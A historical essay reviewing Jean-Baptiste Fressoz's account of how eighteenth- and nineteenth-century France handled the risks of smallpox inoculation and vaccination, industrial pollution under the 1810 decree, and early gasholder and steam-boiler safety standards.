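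D'Alembert made the point with an imaginary world in which nobody lives past 100 and the only fatal disease is smallpox, which kills the same number each year. People there live to 50 on average. Inoculation kills one person in five and guarantees that the other four will live to 100, which raises the average to 80. A state would welcome the change, but perhaps no citizen would be brave or reckless enough to take a one-in-five chance of immediate death. D'Alembert held that no state had the right to demand such a risk of even its humblest citizen.

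The objection is right in principle but much weaker against Bernoulli's numbers, because the death rate in the example is forty times the one he called the worst case. On his assumptions, a child who has not had smallpox has a 1 in 64 chance of dying of it each year (1/8 × 1/8). An operation that kills one in 200 is therefore about as dangerous as four months of going without it, so the gain comes within months. Among 1,300 newborns, smallpox kills 17 in the first year, while the operation would kill six or seven.

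D'Alembert's case is stronger for places where smallpox was rarer. Assuming a constant yearly risk makes sense for a large city where the disease was always present, but in medium-sized English towns epidemics came about every five years. Small villages mostly escaped them, so parents in a remote village could reasonably wait to inoculate their children. Bernoulli suspected that the risk was lower in Paris than in Basel. Dietz and Heesterbeek used deaths in The Hague from 1755 to 1769 to estimate how the risk changed with age, and found that it peaked at around seven.

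D'Alembert also said that people should compare all the dangers they face with and without inoculation, and that the two totals would then look almost the same. Including the other dangers changes the ratio between the totals but not the difference, which is the number of lives saved. His moral point is stronger. Losing a son to smallpox is different from losing him to an operation one chose for him, but Bernoulli counts the two deaths alike. Rohrbasser (2011), in *Les hasards de la variole*, treats d'Alembert's position as an exemplary case of scepticism about applying probability to decisions on human life.

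D'Alembert also devised another way to remove one cause of death from a life table, which works for any disease and needs no assumption about infection. Bernoulli was too angry to read it, and in 1768 he complained to the mathematician Leonhard Euler of "the enormous platitudes of the great d'Alembert".

### Why the calculation persuaded so few

After four years of campaigning, La Condamine could list fewer than a hundred inoculated people in Paris. Ten years later the total for all of France was just over a thousand. Fressoz therefore treats probability as a failed device. Its advocates wanted to turn a frightening choice into a calculation in which every reasonable reader would reach the same answer, and he gives three kinds of reason why it did not work.

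The first moral objection was about consent. Defenders of inoculation said that it sacrificed nobody, because each person accepted the risk freely and nobody knew beforehand who would die. But most of the patients were children, and some parents had an inheritance or a good marriage in mind. Neighbours had no choice either, since an inoculated person could infect them. One opponent warned that the practice would make smallpox "eternal and universal". Bernoulli replied that inoculated smallpox spread far less easily than the natural kind, but he assumed that everyone would be inoculated. As long as only the rich were inoculated, they protected themselves and exposed everyone else. Doctors in the Paris medical faculty also objected to harming a healthy body, and feared that this would lead to endless alterations. The parlements, the high courts of the old regime, banned inoculation in the towns.

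Another reason was psychological. The first people to be inoculated were young aristocrats, who saw the operation as a feat of courage. When the Duke of Orléans had his children inoculated in 1756, a poet wrote an epic about it. A marshal of France, however, saw inoculation as a voluntary danger with no glory in it.

Fressoz gives most weight to the practical reason, that well-off people had better information than a death rate. Inoculated smallpox could be anything from a few spots to a fatal illness, and a death rate leaves out the cases in between. The statistics also came from inoculators, who had an interest in them. Families kept hour-by-hour journals of a patient's fever and pustules, friends read these aloud in salons, and etiquette required a visit to the convalescent. In Besançon in 1764, so many callers came to see the Marquis de Puricelli's inoculated daughter that he uncovered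 her arms to let them inspect the scars. When the Duchess of Boufflers caught smallpox in 1765 despite her inoculation, the writer Horace Walpole reported that Paris talked of nothing else for a month. Rival inoculators publicized one another's accidents to win customers.

This explains how people judged the operation in Paris, but not why the French response differed from the English one. James Jurin, the secretary of the Royal Society, had been publishing comparisons of risk in England since the 1720s, and inoculation became widespread there after about 1750, so calculation evidently did not prevent people from accepting it. The bans and the theology faculty's hostility may explain the French failure as much as the shortcomings of probability do. Inoculation spread fastest on the plantations, where from 1756 slave owners had thousands of enslaved people inoculated without giving them any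 say.

Fressoz found the same pattern in the French campaign against H1N1 influenza in 2009. Officials quoted the odds of a rare nerve disease and expected 75 per cent of people to accept the vaccine, but by early 2010 only 8 per cent had done so. He blamed the belief that risk figures would persuade people, and proposed that public health bodies collect patients' own accounts of side effects.

### The vaccine committee

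In 1798 the English doctor Edward Jenner described vaccination (from *vacca*, Latin for cow), a safer method that used pus from cowpox, a mild disease of cattle. Cowpox does not pass from person to person through the air, so the strongest moral argument against inoculation did not apply to vaccination. According to *Vaccinating the Nation* (2022), the French project began in May 1800 as a charitable venture by doctors, scientists and notables, funded by private subscribers. The interior ministry soon made the vaccine committee responsible for both spreading the practice and monitoring its effects.

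Napoleon refused to make vaccination compulsory, so the state had to persuade people. Fressoz (2018), in *The Vaccine and Its Simulacra*, argues that the committee's purpose was to impose the idea of a risk-free vaccine that protected for life. Its 1803 report claimed that vaccination was a certain protection against smallpox; that it was always safe in itself, and nobody had died of it; that it could be expected to rid Europe of the disease; that it did not predispose anyone to other illnesses; and that no circumstance of a person's life was a reason to avoid it. Fressoz (2025) reproduces these claims in *Variole, retour sur 2 siècles d’inoculation et de vaccination*, a set of lecture slides.

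The committee supported these claims with trials on children. Bernoulli had suggested in 1760 that the authorities inoculate orphans in a public hospital and publish the results, and the committee used foundlings, whose parents were not there to refuse. It also gave some vaccinated children real smallpox to see whether they were immune. The trials met moral opposition, and Beaurain (2012), in *Fressoz Jean-Baptiste, L’apocalypse joyeuse*, a review of the French book, notes that the government needed new legal and ideological arguments to overcome it. The trials were good evidence that the vaccine worked in the short run, but they could not show whether it still worked ten or twenty years later.

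Markus Herz, a Berlin physician, made that criticism in 1802. In comments that Fressoz found in the committee's papers, Herz wrote that two years' experience was far too little and that 50,000 or 100,000 trials could not settle a question about long-term effects. He wanted doctors to stop vaccinating, watch the people already vaccinated for eight or ten years, publish the results, vaccinate perhaps another 100,000, and make the practice general only after a generation. Dr Vaumes had warned in 1800 that the vaccine might transmit syphilis.

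Both men proved partly right, but Herz's plan would have led to many deaths. Bernoulli had estimated that smallpox killed roughly 60,000 people a year in France. At that rate, an eight-year pause would have led to as many as 480,000 deaths, or perhaps half that if vaccinators had reached only half of all children.

### Images and missing accidents

When a vaccinated child caught smallpox, the committee could say that the child had received a "false vaccine", because the pustule had differed from the committee's detailed day-by-day pictures and descriptions of a true one. Or it could say that the illness was "varioloid", a milder disease, rather than smallpox. With both categories available, hardly any case could count against the claim of certain protection. Both had some basis, since some vaccinations did fail to take and vaccinated people who catch smallpox often have a mild form of it.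 But the committee used them to avoid the conclusion that immunity wears off, which it resisted into the 1830s.

Fressoz traces how other accidents disappeared from the record as reports passed from mayors to departmental committees to the central committee in Paris. Vaccinators often saw ulcers, swellings and rashes, and noted them in the "observations" column of their tables. The officials compiling these tables copied the totals and usually left out the remarks. The central committee's reports gave exact numbers of vaccinations, but described the frequency of complications in phrases ranging from "very rarely" to "very often". Some of this loss can be explained without any intent to deceive, because adding up tables leaves out whatever is not a number.

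Other measures were deliberate. Most vaccinators were *officiers de santé*, a lower grade of medical practitioner, and the prefects' administrations paid them bonuses based on how many people they vaccinated. The few who publicised accidents faced medical juries and departmental committees that could take away their right to practise. Two interior ministers, Chaptal and then Fouché, required newspapers and medical journals to get the committee's approval before printing anything about vaccination. Officials also used the imperial family to promote vaccination. After Napoleon had his infant son vaccinated, a circular quoted in *Napoléon et la variole* (Le Quotidien du Médecin) held up the boy as an example and called vaccination a gift from heaven.

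The most serious hidden danger was syphilis. Vaccinators usually worked from arm to arm, taking matter from one child's pustule to vaccinate the next, so a child with undiagnosed syphilis could infect others. Inoculators had understood this risk in the 1760s, but official medicine no longer recognized it after 1800. An Italian journal reported an outbreak from impure vaccine in 1824. The French committee changed its position only in the 1860s, after a series of scandals involving hundreds of infected children. Vaccinators then gave up the arm-to-arm method and grew the virus on cows.

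### A false assurance about a good vaccine

Vaccination saved an enormous number of lives. Under Napoleon, vaccinators reached one newborn in two in nearly half of the French departments, and smallpox cases fell to 75 per cent below the level of 1789. Life expectancy in France rose from 30 years in 1800 to 37 in 1810. Vaccination can explain only part of that rise, since Bernoulli calculated that even eliminating smallpox completely would add about three years. Vaccination eventually eradicated the disease. Albou, in a French history of smallpox, describes the last patients: a man in Somalia who caught it in October 1977 and recovered, and a photographer in Birmingham who died in 1978 after the virus escaped from a laboratory.

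The decision to vaccinate was therefore right, although the assurance that accompanied it was false. Smallpox does not fit Publishers Weekly's summary of *Happy Apocalypse* (2024) as a study of how "harmful technologies" overcame public resistance. A device of disinhibition can promote something good, so the reassurance alone does not show that the technology was a mistake. This also affects how far Fressoz's choice of cases supports his general thesis.

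The false assurance still did harm. In 1803 the committee could not have known that immunity fades, and its claim of certain protection may have been an honest mistake. By the 1820s it had evidence to the contrary and explained it away. French doctors did not generally adopt revaccination until the 1840s, so for years people whose protection had worn off believed they were safe. Arm-to-arm vaccination continued for some forty years after the Italian report. Delaying revaccination and keeping the arm-to-arm method were wrong decisions within a sound programme, and an agency that counted accidents openly would have had good reason to correct them sooner.

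Fressoz argues that mass vaccination depended on this administration of ignorance. The contrast with inoculation offers some support, since people refused inoculation when they heard about its risk and accepted vaccination when they heard that it had none. But the two procedures differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove his claim. Vaccination was much safer, cost patients little or nothing, did not spread smallpox to the neighbours, and had the government's backing. No French department tried telling parents about the risks, so nobody knows how many would have refused if the committees had been honest.

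The critics could also be wrong. In 1849 Hector Carnot argued that vaccination had only moved deaths from children to adults, citing a fall in the remaining life expectancy of twenty-year-old Parisians from 37 years at the end of the eighteenth century to 26 in 1844. The statistician Bertillon later showed that Carnot's use of the mortality tables was doubtful, but by then the medical press was reporting the dispute as an open question. The committee had based its case on the vaccine being perfect, so each admitted accident seemed to threaten the whole practice. When the National Assembly began to debate compulsory vaccination in the 1880s, supporters still presented the complete absence of risk as the condition for passing the law.

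## Pollution law: from prohibition to permits and compensation

The fumes from the soda works that opened in France in 1809 burned the surrounding vegetation, so nobody could deny the harm in the way the vaccine committee could deny that vaccination did any. The government granted manufacturers permits that protected them from closure, and left their neighbours to seek compensation in court. Fressoz treats this compensation as a device of disinhibition, along with a change in medical theory that made fumes seem less important. Other historians of French pollution agree that the law favoured industry, but they question how much it changed and show that residents sometimes used it to their own advantage.

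### Removal under the old police

In eighteenth-century France, "police" meant the whole administration of a town, and the medical theory of the *circumfusa* made clean air part of its work. Antoine-François Prost de Royer, a former head of police in Lyon, wrote that air belongs to everyone and that private profit counts for nothing against public health. *Payer pour polluer* (Fressoz, 2013) also describes an argument from property law. Lawyers classed smoke that drifted next door as an easement, a burden that one property places on another, and held that a workshop owner had no right to impose it.

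A complaint could therefore get rid of a workshop. The historian Le Roux (2009) gives many examples in *La mise à distance de l’insalubrité et du risque industriel en ville*. In 1725 the authorities destroyed seven oil works, a pottery and a plaster kiln in villages west of Paris because of their smoke. A ruling of 1728 forbade craftsmen to keep or work any material inside the city that could spoil the air, and the police used it against trades that no other rule mentioned. In Orléans in 1775, residents who feared fire and fumes opposed a new refinery, and the mayor and the Parlement sided with them.

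This system moved pollution more than it reduced it. Paris pushed its foulest trades to the river Bièvre, to an island in the Seine and to the refuse dump at Montfaucon, but people lived near some of these places too. In 1732 the royal council sided with the tanners and dyers of the Bièvre against its residents. Butchers kept about fifty slaughterhouses in the middle of Paris until the Revolution. Still, workshop owners could never be sure they would be allowed to stay where they were, and the chemical manufacturers objected to this uncertainty.

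### Chaptal and the price of lead

France had about a dozen sulphuric acid works in 1789 and more than forty by the end of the Empire. Manufacturers made the acid in lead chambers, each of which required five tonnes of metal and cost some 30,000 francs. From 1809 they also used the acid in the Leblanc process to make artificial soda for soap and glass. Making two tonnes of soda released a tonne of hydrochloric acid vapour.

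Manufacturers could have condensed much of this vapour by working slowly, in small batches and closed vessels. But the lead chambers decayed even when idle, so they wanted to run them continuously. Fressoz argues that these fixed costs created the demand for a new kind of law. Chaptal made this demand in a December 1804 report with Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, a fellow chemist and manufacturer. They wrote that nobody would risk money on a factory while "a simple police magistrate" could make or ruin its owner.

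After many people petitioned against the soda works in 1809, the interior minister, Montalivet, asked the Institut, the national academy, for advice. It appointed Chaptal, Guyton and three other chemists, all of whom had interests in manufacturing. In their report, they nevertheless called the complaints about soda only too well founded and said it was common knowledge that nearly all the neighbouring properties had suffered. The government therefore knew of the harm before it wrote the law, although it knew more about the damage to crops than about the effects on people's lungs.

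Officials in Rouen had already improvised a solution. In January 1810 the prefect, Savoye-Rollin, moved four soda makers from a suburb to a heath outside the city, as the old police might have done. The forestry service asked him to make them condense their vapours, because a forest began 100 metres from the furnaces. He refused because soda was profitable only if made quickly and in large quantities. Instead, he made them compensate the forestry service for every hectare of woodland that became sterile, splitting the cost in proportion to their output.

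### The decree of 1810

Montalivet turned this approach into national law with the decree of 15 October 1810, which Barles, Guillerme and Lestel (2009) describe as the first national regulation of its kind that officials seriously applied. It required a permit for any new workshop that gave off an unhealthy or unpleasant smell, and sorted workshops into three classes:

- First-class works, such as soda factories, had to stand away from homes. Officials posted notices in every commune within five kilometres and collected objections, and the Council of State, the highest administrative body, ruled on the permit.
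- Second-class works could stand near homes if the prefect was satisfied that they would not inconvenience the neighbours.
- Third-class works could stay among homes, under the supervision of local officials.

Before the Revolution, a neighbour could complain to a police commissioner at any time and hope to have the workshop removed or its owner fined. Under the 1810 decree, the neighbour could object during the inquiry, but once the manufacturer had a permit, the neighbour could only sue in a civil court for proven losses. The Penal Code of the same year still punished anyone who left things that gave off unhealthy fumes outside a building, but the decree sent disputes over factories to the civil courts. A memorandum written for a Marseille landowner in 1816 criticised the law for punishing a poor man who damaged a few grapes while sparing a manufacturer who did it on a large scale.

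Permits did not protect every factory permanently. A factory that dried blood from Paris's slaughterhouses opened in 1823, and the Council of State closed it after 1834, following about ten years of complaints from neighbours.

### The health council's distances

Le Roux thinks that historians have exaggerated how much the 1810 decree broke with the past. Sending dirty trades away was an old practice, and the decree set no minimum distance. An earlier bill would have kept forges, glassworks and similar workshops thirty metres from any home, but Bonaparte's coup of 1799 ended discussion of it. The Institut's chemists said that sites and gases varied too much for a single minimum. Local experts therefore decided the distance, and Le Roux attributes more of the change to them than to the decree.

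In Paris these experts sat on the health council, founded in 1802 to advise the prefect of police. The gut-makers, who cleaned animal intestines to make cord, worked under both systems. In 1762 the royal council allowed one of them to work only if he stayed about 300 metres from any home, and in 1788 the police closed another's workshop in the Saint-Marcel district for breaking this rule. In 1819 the prefect of police cut the distance to 100 metres, although gut-works were growing larger. Luzy, a gut-maker who wanted to move to a site beside the Seine, got his permit after drawing a circle of 100 metres on a plan and noting that the buildings inside it were empty or his own.

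The council rarely gave a distance. Le Roux found one in only about twenty of more than 3,000 reports from 1806 to 1825, usually where the council wanted to show that objectors were wrong. In 1820 it approved a pottery kiln at Choisy-le-Roi that stood nine and eleven metres from two girls' boarding schools, reasoning that nobody complained of larger kilns in Paris. Another report examined how the wind would carry smoke from a proposed glassworks at Charenton, but left out the east wind, the only one that would have blown it over the village.

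Jean-Pierre Darcet, a soda manufacturer who joined the council in December 1813, gave it a consistent policy of making factories clean enough to stay in the city, through better furnaces and enclosed processes. Some of this must have helped the neighbours. He was less willing to allow factories in rich districts. In 1816 he opposed a sugar refinery in the Chaussée d'Antin because of the district's fine houses and the class of its residents. Five years later the council supported a soda works in a hamlet south of Paris, noting that the workers there were "very tolerant" of one another and less easily offended by vapours.

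### The soda dispute at Septêmes

The best-documented dispute took place at Septêmes, a village of olive groves and country houses north of Marseille. In a set of lecture slides, Fressoz (2017) lists six chemical manufacturers there in 1810. Their neighbours first asked for the old remedy. In 1816, when the prefect opened an inquiry into yet another factory, they marched to his office. The interior minister responded with a letter telling the prefect to protect the factories, by force if necessary, and officials posted it in the village. In an 1824 inquiry, 82 of the village's 104 landowners gave evidence.

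From 1816 they also sued. The manufacturers appealed against every judgment, expecting small farmers to run out of money, and dozens did settle. About sixty carried on, because local lawyers advanced the costs in return for a share of the damages. The courts in Marseille and Aix awarded money for lost crops, the fall in the property's value, and the owner's lost enjoyment of it. One landowner won 24,000 francs plus 4,000 a year. A judge had spent two summers in town to keep his grandchildren away from the fumes, and he recovered the rent of a large house and the tax on the wine he had brought in.

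The losing side paid for the experts, and their reports cost manufacturers more than most of the damages did. Acid fog depended on the wind and humidity, so in 1822 three experts stayed on a widow's land day and night for a month. They saw the fog three times, then used the Marseille observatory's weather records to work out how often the same conditions had occurred. In another case the expert report cost 2,993 francs and the farmer won 40 francs a year, the price of using a neighbour's wash-house. Fressoz estimates that the reports cost between 200,000 and 300,000 francs in all, when the new national academy of medicine had a budget of 40,000 francs a year.

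Louis Cappeau, president of the royal court at Aix, wanted to go further and restore the power to remove factories. He argued that a permit was only a prediction that the neighbours would not suffer, and that proof of damage should cancel it. He saw a factory as a private business, with no claim to the privileges of a road or a canal. He also thought money could never fully repair the harm, because compensation forced owners to accept payment in place of the land they had chosen to enjoy. He pointed out that nobody would be paid for the soil that washed off the hills once the fumes had killed the trees.

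The manufacturers begged the government to take these cases away from the courts. Its advisory committee on manufactures refused in 1823, predicting that a manufacturer who paid heavy damages would soon have to find a way to condense the vapours. Economists now call this the polluter-pays principle, and Fressoz is right that it existed long before the OECD, a group of rich countries, adopted it in the 1970s. But the prediction failed, because the manufacturers feared that neighbours would go on suing over whatever vapour escaped, and none wanted to be the only one to pay for the equipment. They acted only after the interior minister, Corbière, overruled the committee and gave them a year to condense their vapours or close.

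Under threat of closure, one of them, Rougier, then cut covered trenches 600 metres long into the limestone hills and passed the vapour through them with running water. Grass and orchards recovered, and between 1826 and 1828 the neighbours lost many of their cases. But the trenches weakened the furnaces' draught and cut output by about a third. The risk of lawsuits kept them in use, and manufacturers had a reason to neglect them wherever nobody was likely to sue. On the coast south of Marseille, one company condensed only half its acid and paid its neighbours every year instead of condensing the rest.

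In 1827 the manufacturers' lawyer won them a wider victory by persuading the Court of Cassation, the highest civil court, that a fall in property value was a future loss, since the owner might never sell, and that only the administration could deal with it. Until 1850 most neighbours could claim only for material damage such as lost crops. The principle of compensation survived, but polluting cost manufacturers much less.

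### Compensation as a device

Septêmes was unusual because its residents included judges and rich landowners. Chaptal's son ran a larger works near Fos, in poorer country to the west. The company there, which had a capital of 1.2 million francs, signed ten-year contracts with farmers and paid 2,980 francs in compensation between 1809 and 1824. It also bought land for a kilometre around the works and granted grazing rights to farmers who dropped their complaints. A farmer named Sabatier sued, lost in 1828 and died during his appeal, leaving his heirs with 928 francs in legal costs. The company took over the costs of the first trial, and the family promised in writing to stay out of court.

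These agreements fit Fressoz's account closely. Both sides knew about the damage, and the payment made it a normal business expense. Fressoz concludes that compensation "accompanied and justified" the ruin of landscapes and did not prevent it. His evidence from England suggests that weaker rights to compensation made the damage worse. English landowners had to prove which factory had caused the damage, while a French court could charge all the works in a district in proportion to their output. Around St Helens and Widnes, near Liverpool, manufacturers built chimneys up to 100 metres tall, and a lawyer who had worked for them explained that these mixed the fumes so that nobody could trace them. One landowner received £500 for losses that an expert had put at £17,000. The comparison is imperfect because the two towns made about eleven times as much soda in 1850 as all the Marseille works had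 in the 1820s.

It is also unclear how much the decree helped industry. After the wars, the government allowed natural soda back into France but taxed it at a prohibitive 15 francs a quintal. Without that duty, foreign competition might have closed some of the works at Septêmes regardless of the pollution law.

### From bad air to poverty

In 1807 a Paris police commissioner, Masson, reasoned that vapours that harmed plants must harm lungs even more. The decree weakened this kind of complaint by distinguishing unhealthy workshops from merely unpleasant ones. Anyone could call a smell unpleasant, but officials and their experts decided whether it was unhealthy.

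The experts then set out to show that many trades were harmless. In 1829 Darcet and the doctor Alexandre Parent-Duchâtelet published a study of tobacco workers in the first volume of a new journal of public hygiene. They wrote that proving a factory harmless took more facts than proving it harmful, and that such work would greatly help manufacturers inside Paris. Two years later Louis-François Benoiston de Châteauneuf reported that 2.5 per cent of the plasterers who entered Paris hospitals died of consumption, against 4.7 per cent of the writers, and concluded that dust did not raise the risk. His figures could not show this because they left out everyone who fell ill and never reached a hospital, and plasterers with weak lungs may have changed trades before they needed one.

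In a much better study of 1830, Louis-René Villermé compared death rates across the districts of Paris and found that they followed residents' income and had little to do with narrow streets, the nearness of the river or the presence of workshops. Poverty does kill, and his result helped to found social medicine. It also suited manufacturers, because it implied that factories would improve health by bringing wages. Barthe considers Fressoz's pages on this reversal among the richest in the book. But fumes can do harm even where poverty does more, and the health council had been steering factories towards poor districts, which made the two causes hard to separate.

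These studies came out almost twenty years after the decree, so they cannot explain why the government adopted it, but they helped officials to go on granting permits. The change had begun earlier in practice. When the people of Septêmes complained of illness, the manufacturers answered that deaths in the village had fallen since the factories opened, and the prefect's staff paid little attention. After that, the residents talked more about trees and soil. According to a review in La Vie des idées of a history of pollution by Le Roux and François Jarrige, Paris hospitals regularly warned about white lead, a well-known poison, but the health council's doctors avoided the question and wrote about scientific progress and French competitiveness.

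### Residents and the right to health

Geneviève Massard-Guilbaud's *Histoire de la pollution industrielle* (2010) follows the decree up to 1914, mainly through local archives. Jarrige, who has edited a book with Fressoz, summarises and criticises her book in *Free Markets, Free Polluters*. Massard-Guilbaud agrees with Fressoz on the origins of the law, arguing that the decree served above all to forestall disputes and shield manufacturers from complaints, and that it gave chemists power at the expense of doctors. She also notes that Chaptal and another chemist, Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac, helped to classify factories while they had large interests in the industry.

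She differs on what happened next. Townspeople and workers learned to use the inquiries and permit conditions against the decree's purpose, to try to recover the protection that the old police had offered. She describes the provincial health councils, which earlier historians had dismissed as half asleep, as active and competent. She also finds that complaints did not come only from the middle class, and that the real division was between people who made their living from industry and people who did not. This corrects the impression that Septêmes gives, with its judges and country houses. Her evidence comes mostly from the second half of the century, however, and Jarrige thinks this hides how strongly the early period favoured industry, so both historians may be right about the years they know best.

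Winning a decision did not always help. Massard-Guilbaud describes a "war of attrition" in which manufacturers ignored most of the prefects' orders, and France had no inspectors for these factories until 1917. She finds that people were defending their health, work and homes, with no early wish to protect nature for its own sake. Cappeau's worry about hillsides with no owner comes close to an exception, though he too was thinking of soil that people needed.

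Massard-Guilbaud concludes that the air in many places did improve over the century. Jarrige objects that part of the improvement came from moving the dirtiest work out of the towns, and later out of France. The history of the soda industry supports his objection. By the 1870s a few isolated works made nearly all French soda, including one at Salindres, a village near Alès. Its founder, Henri Merle, became mayor in 1870, and his deputy director was the justice of the peace, the type of magistrate with whom the farmers of Septêmes had started their lawsuits. Neighbours still brought dozens of cases when the company stopped paying compensation in 1871, and the government had to send health experts. In 1876 the local health council came to judge further complaints. It was impressed by the company's church, shop and medical service, and called the factory "a model establishment".

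## Gas, steam and railways: safety standards and blame

Under the 1810 decree, officials dealt with dangerous or dirty factories mainly by deciding how far from homes they should stand. That did not work for gas lighting, because early pipes leaked so badly that a gasworks had to be close to the streets it lit. Manufacturers who used steam also wanted to stay near their city customers. In the 1820s the French government therefore prescribed the design of the machines themselves. Fressoz regards these rules as the first technical safety standards and as another device of disinhibition. The rules made gasholders and boilers safer, and also made them legal in cities where many residents did not want them.

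### The gasholder in the Faubourg Poissonnière

A gasholder is a large metal bell that stands open end down in a tank of water and rises as gas fills it. By 1823 the engineer Antoine Pauwels had built one for the Compagnie française d'éclairage in the rue du Faubourg-Poissonnière, near the fashionable boulevards. It held 200,000 cubic feet (about 5,700 cubic metres), ten times as much as the largest in London. Paris had only two earlier gas plants, a small one in the Luxembourg gardens and a prototype at the Saint-Louis hospital.

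Party politics intensified the quarrel, as Fressoz (2014) recounts in *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820*. The prefect of police, Anglès, had authorised the gasholder in 1821 under a liberal government, and he later appeared among the shareholders with the liberal banker Laffitte. The ultra-royalists then took power. Baron Walckenaer, who led the opponents, belonged to the Institut and held a post at the Council of State. His allies were well-off neighbours who also feared for the value of their houses.

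They imagined an explosion that would raze Paris. "Six hundred thousand citizens are at the mercy of a single malfunction," one pamphleteer wrote, and another said a million lives were at risk. They recalled the gunpowder factory at Grenelle, in Paris, where an explosion in 1794 had caused more than a thousand casualties. According to *The Grenelle Gunpowder Factory Explosion* (2017), the revolutionary authorities had set up the factory without the usual inquiry among the neighbours.

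The comparison exaggerated the danger, because gunpowder contains its own oxygen, while gas explodes only after it has mixed with air. According to Fressoz's background paper for the World Bank, *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, a gasholder explosion at the Nine Elms works in London killed 12 people in 1865. But Walckenaer had a better argument. He accepted that an explosion was very improbable and asked who knew "the exact measure of this probability". He thought the government should not accept any uncertainty with so much at stake. The petitioners added that insurance companies would not cover their houses or the gasholder. The academicians who favoured gas, some of whom had invested in it, agreed that an explosion would be a disaster for the neighbourhood, but called it practically impossible.

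Other critics doubted that anyone understood the new system. The English chemist Humphry Davy told a House of Commons inquiry that small experiments were an unsafe guide to something 100,000 times larger. A French academician warned that gas would turn "every house into a delicate physical instrument". In 1819 the chemist Clément-Désormes had called for public debates on inventions, arguing that technicians judged only whether a machine worked and that other people knew more about its worth to society. These doubts proved reasonable. In the 1840s about a quarter of the gas in Paris was still leaking, and irregular pressure could make a customer's flame leap a foot high or go out, which was dangerous when the gas came back.

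### How the Academy's advice became law

On 10 September 1823 the Council of State annulled Pauwels's permit, ruling that the matter was too important for a prefect to decide. A court sentenced a newspaper editor to three months in prison for an article about the affair. The government now had to classify gasworks under the 1810 decree. If it put them in the first class, Pauwels would have to take his works down and rebuild them outside Paris. The government asked the Academy of Sciences for a report. Two of the five members who wrote it, Gay-Lussac and Darcet, had helped to design the gas plant at the Saint-Louis hospital.

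Castelbajac, the official in charge, sent the academicians the evidence from the British inquiry with his own summary, and asked them to consider the dangers of gas "and their remedies". He never raised the possibility of removing the gasholder. They took most of their precautions from English engineers. Other precautions matched what Pauwels had already built, including chimneys a hundred feet high and a fireproof roof. The academicians set no limit on the size of a gasholder.

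Officials and a council representing trade and manufacturing then shortened the list. They kept fixed equipment that an inspector could check in one visit, such as guide rods to stop the bell from swinging, a second suspension chain, a buried tank and a safety pipe. Fressoz explains that they dropped whatever would have needed constant supervision. This accounts for some of the cuts, including the Academy's proposal that the companies shut a tap outside every house each morning, but not all. The final rules also left out the Academy's proposal to bury gas pipes at least a metre deep, safe from frost and vibration, although an inspector could have checked the depth before workmen filled in the trench.

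A royal order of August 1824 put gasworks in the second class, so companies could build them among houses. Two academicians, Héron de Villefosse and Thénard, had suggested leaving Pauwels's works alone and banning future ones from towns. Their colleagues replied that companies had invested six million francs on the government's word, and that one industry should not have two laws. The Academy had also encouraged the French inventor Philippe Lebon in the 1790s, and the king owned shares in the company that lit the Opéra. In the clearest case of a fait accompli in Fressoz's work, the government treated every company equally by writing a national rule that suited Pauwels's gasholder, the largest in the world.

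The victory may not have lasted everywhere. Vázquez-Fariñas (2024), in *The regulation and expansion of the gas industry*, reports that an order of September 1828 moved gas extraction plants into the first class, which would have kept new ones away from homes. Fressoz does not discuss this order, but he records that experts found in 1835 that Pauwels had departed from the rules. He also records that the gas companies defended such departures by arguing that their methods were better than those in an old text. They had a point, since Pauwels's gasholder was the first with a guide rod, and in 1846 he patented a regulator that steadied the pressure in the pipes and reduced leaks.

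### Boilers and a formula in the law

High-pressure boilers reached France in 1815. They worked at more than two atmospheres, usually five to ten, and got two or three times as much work from the same coal. Some exploded while the pressure was falling or just as the safety valve opened, and nobody understood why. Engineers proposed that red-hot iron was turning water into hydrogen, or that the water was floating on a cushion of its own steam until it suddenly touched the hot metal. Some inventors avoided steam altogether. The *zoolique*, a boat built in Nantes, used a horse to turn its paddle wheels.

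In March 1822, after reports of explosions in Britain and the United States, the interior minister, Corbière, banned high-pressure boilers within 70 metres of any home. The Paris health council refused to apply the ban. It argued that anyone could turn a low-pressure boiler into a high-pressure one by putting a weight on the safety valve, so the ban threatened every steam engine in the city. That July it approved a boiler on the owner's promise to stay below two atmospheres. The prefect of police rejected the approval because nobody could check the promise, and said that safety had to come from the construction of the machine.

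Before the Revolution, guilds oversaw the safety of what their members made. Their rules were local and mostly unwritten. In Paris, the masons' own court developed its rules case by case as it punished bad work. Some rules were written down, such as a Paris police order of 1672 that included a drawing of a correctly built hearth. The Revolution abolished the guilds, which had no knowledge of steam. The government now wanted scientists to work out one correct form in advance for the whole country.

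In April 1823 a committee of the Academy that included Laplace and Ampère recommended a second safety valve that workers could not reach. It also recommended a pair of plates, made of an alloy of lead, tin and bismuth, that would melt and release the steam when it became too hot and its pressure therefore too high. An ordinance of 29 October 1823 made both devices compulsory. Under the *Seconde instruction relative à l'exécution de l'ordonnance royale du 29 octobre 1823*, a maker could not sell a high-pressure boiler until officials had tested it with a hydraulic press at five times its working pressure and stamped it. A state mining engineer in each département was to inspect the boilers once a year.

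The government had ordered the plates before it knew at what temperature they should melt. Steam gets hotter as its pressure rises, but nobody had measured the relation precisely at high pressures. The government asked the Academy to measure it up to 24 atmospheres, and physicists ran a twenty-metre glass tube up the tower of the collège Henri IV in Paris. The detailed instruction on the plates and the pressure test came out only in 1825. The administration explained in the *Circulaire du 19 mai 1825, à MM. les Préfets des départemens* that it had first needed exact and repeated experiments.

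A circular of 16 April 1828 added a formula for the thickness of the boiler wall:

*t* = 0.018 *d* (*n* − 1) + 3

Here *t* is the minimum thickness, *d* the diameter and *n* the highest working pressure in atmospheres. Fressoz gives no units, but the formula makes sense with *t* in millimetres and *d* in centimetres. The 1 is the pressure of the outside air, which pushes back against the steam. A boiler one metre wide needed a wall of 0.018 × 100 × 4 + 3 = 10.2 millimetres at five atmospheres, and 17.4 millimetres at nine. Steam strains the wall in proportion to both the pressure and the diameter, so a tube ten centimetres wide needed 3.7 millimetres at five atmospheres.

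The engineers had calculated the wall thickness needed to withstand twice the test pressure, or ten times the working pressure. Without the extra 3 millimetres, the wall in the first example would be under a stress of about 28 newtons per square millimetre, roughly a tenth of what wrought iron can take. The mining administration wanted boilers to be able to pass the test again after years of wear. Makers complained of wasted metal, and British engineers thought the quality of the iron mattered more than its thickness.

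Fressoz believes this was the first equation to define the legal form of a technical object. He also argues that the standards did not hold back invention, since they gave makers a reason to avoid wide boilers. The French engineer Julien Belleville heated water in narrow tubes instead and advertised his boilers as explosion-proof. The British navy fitted them to its cruisers in the 1890s.

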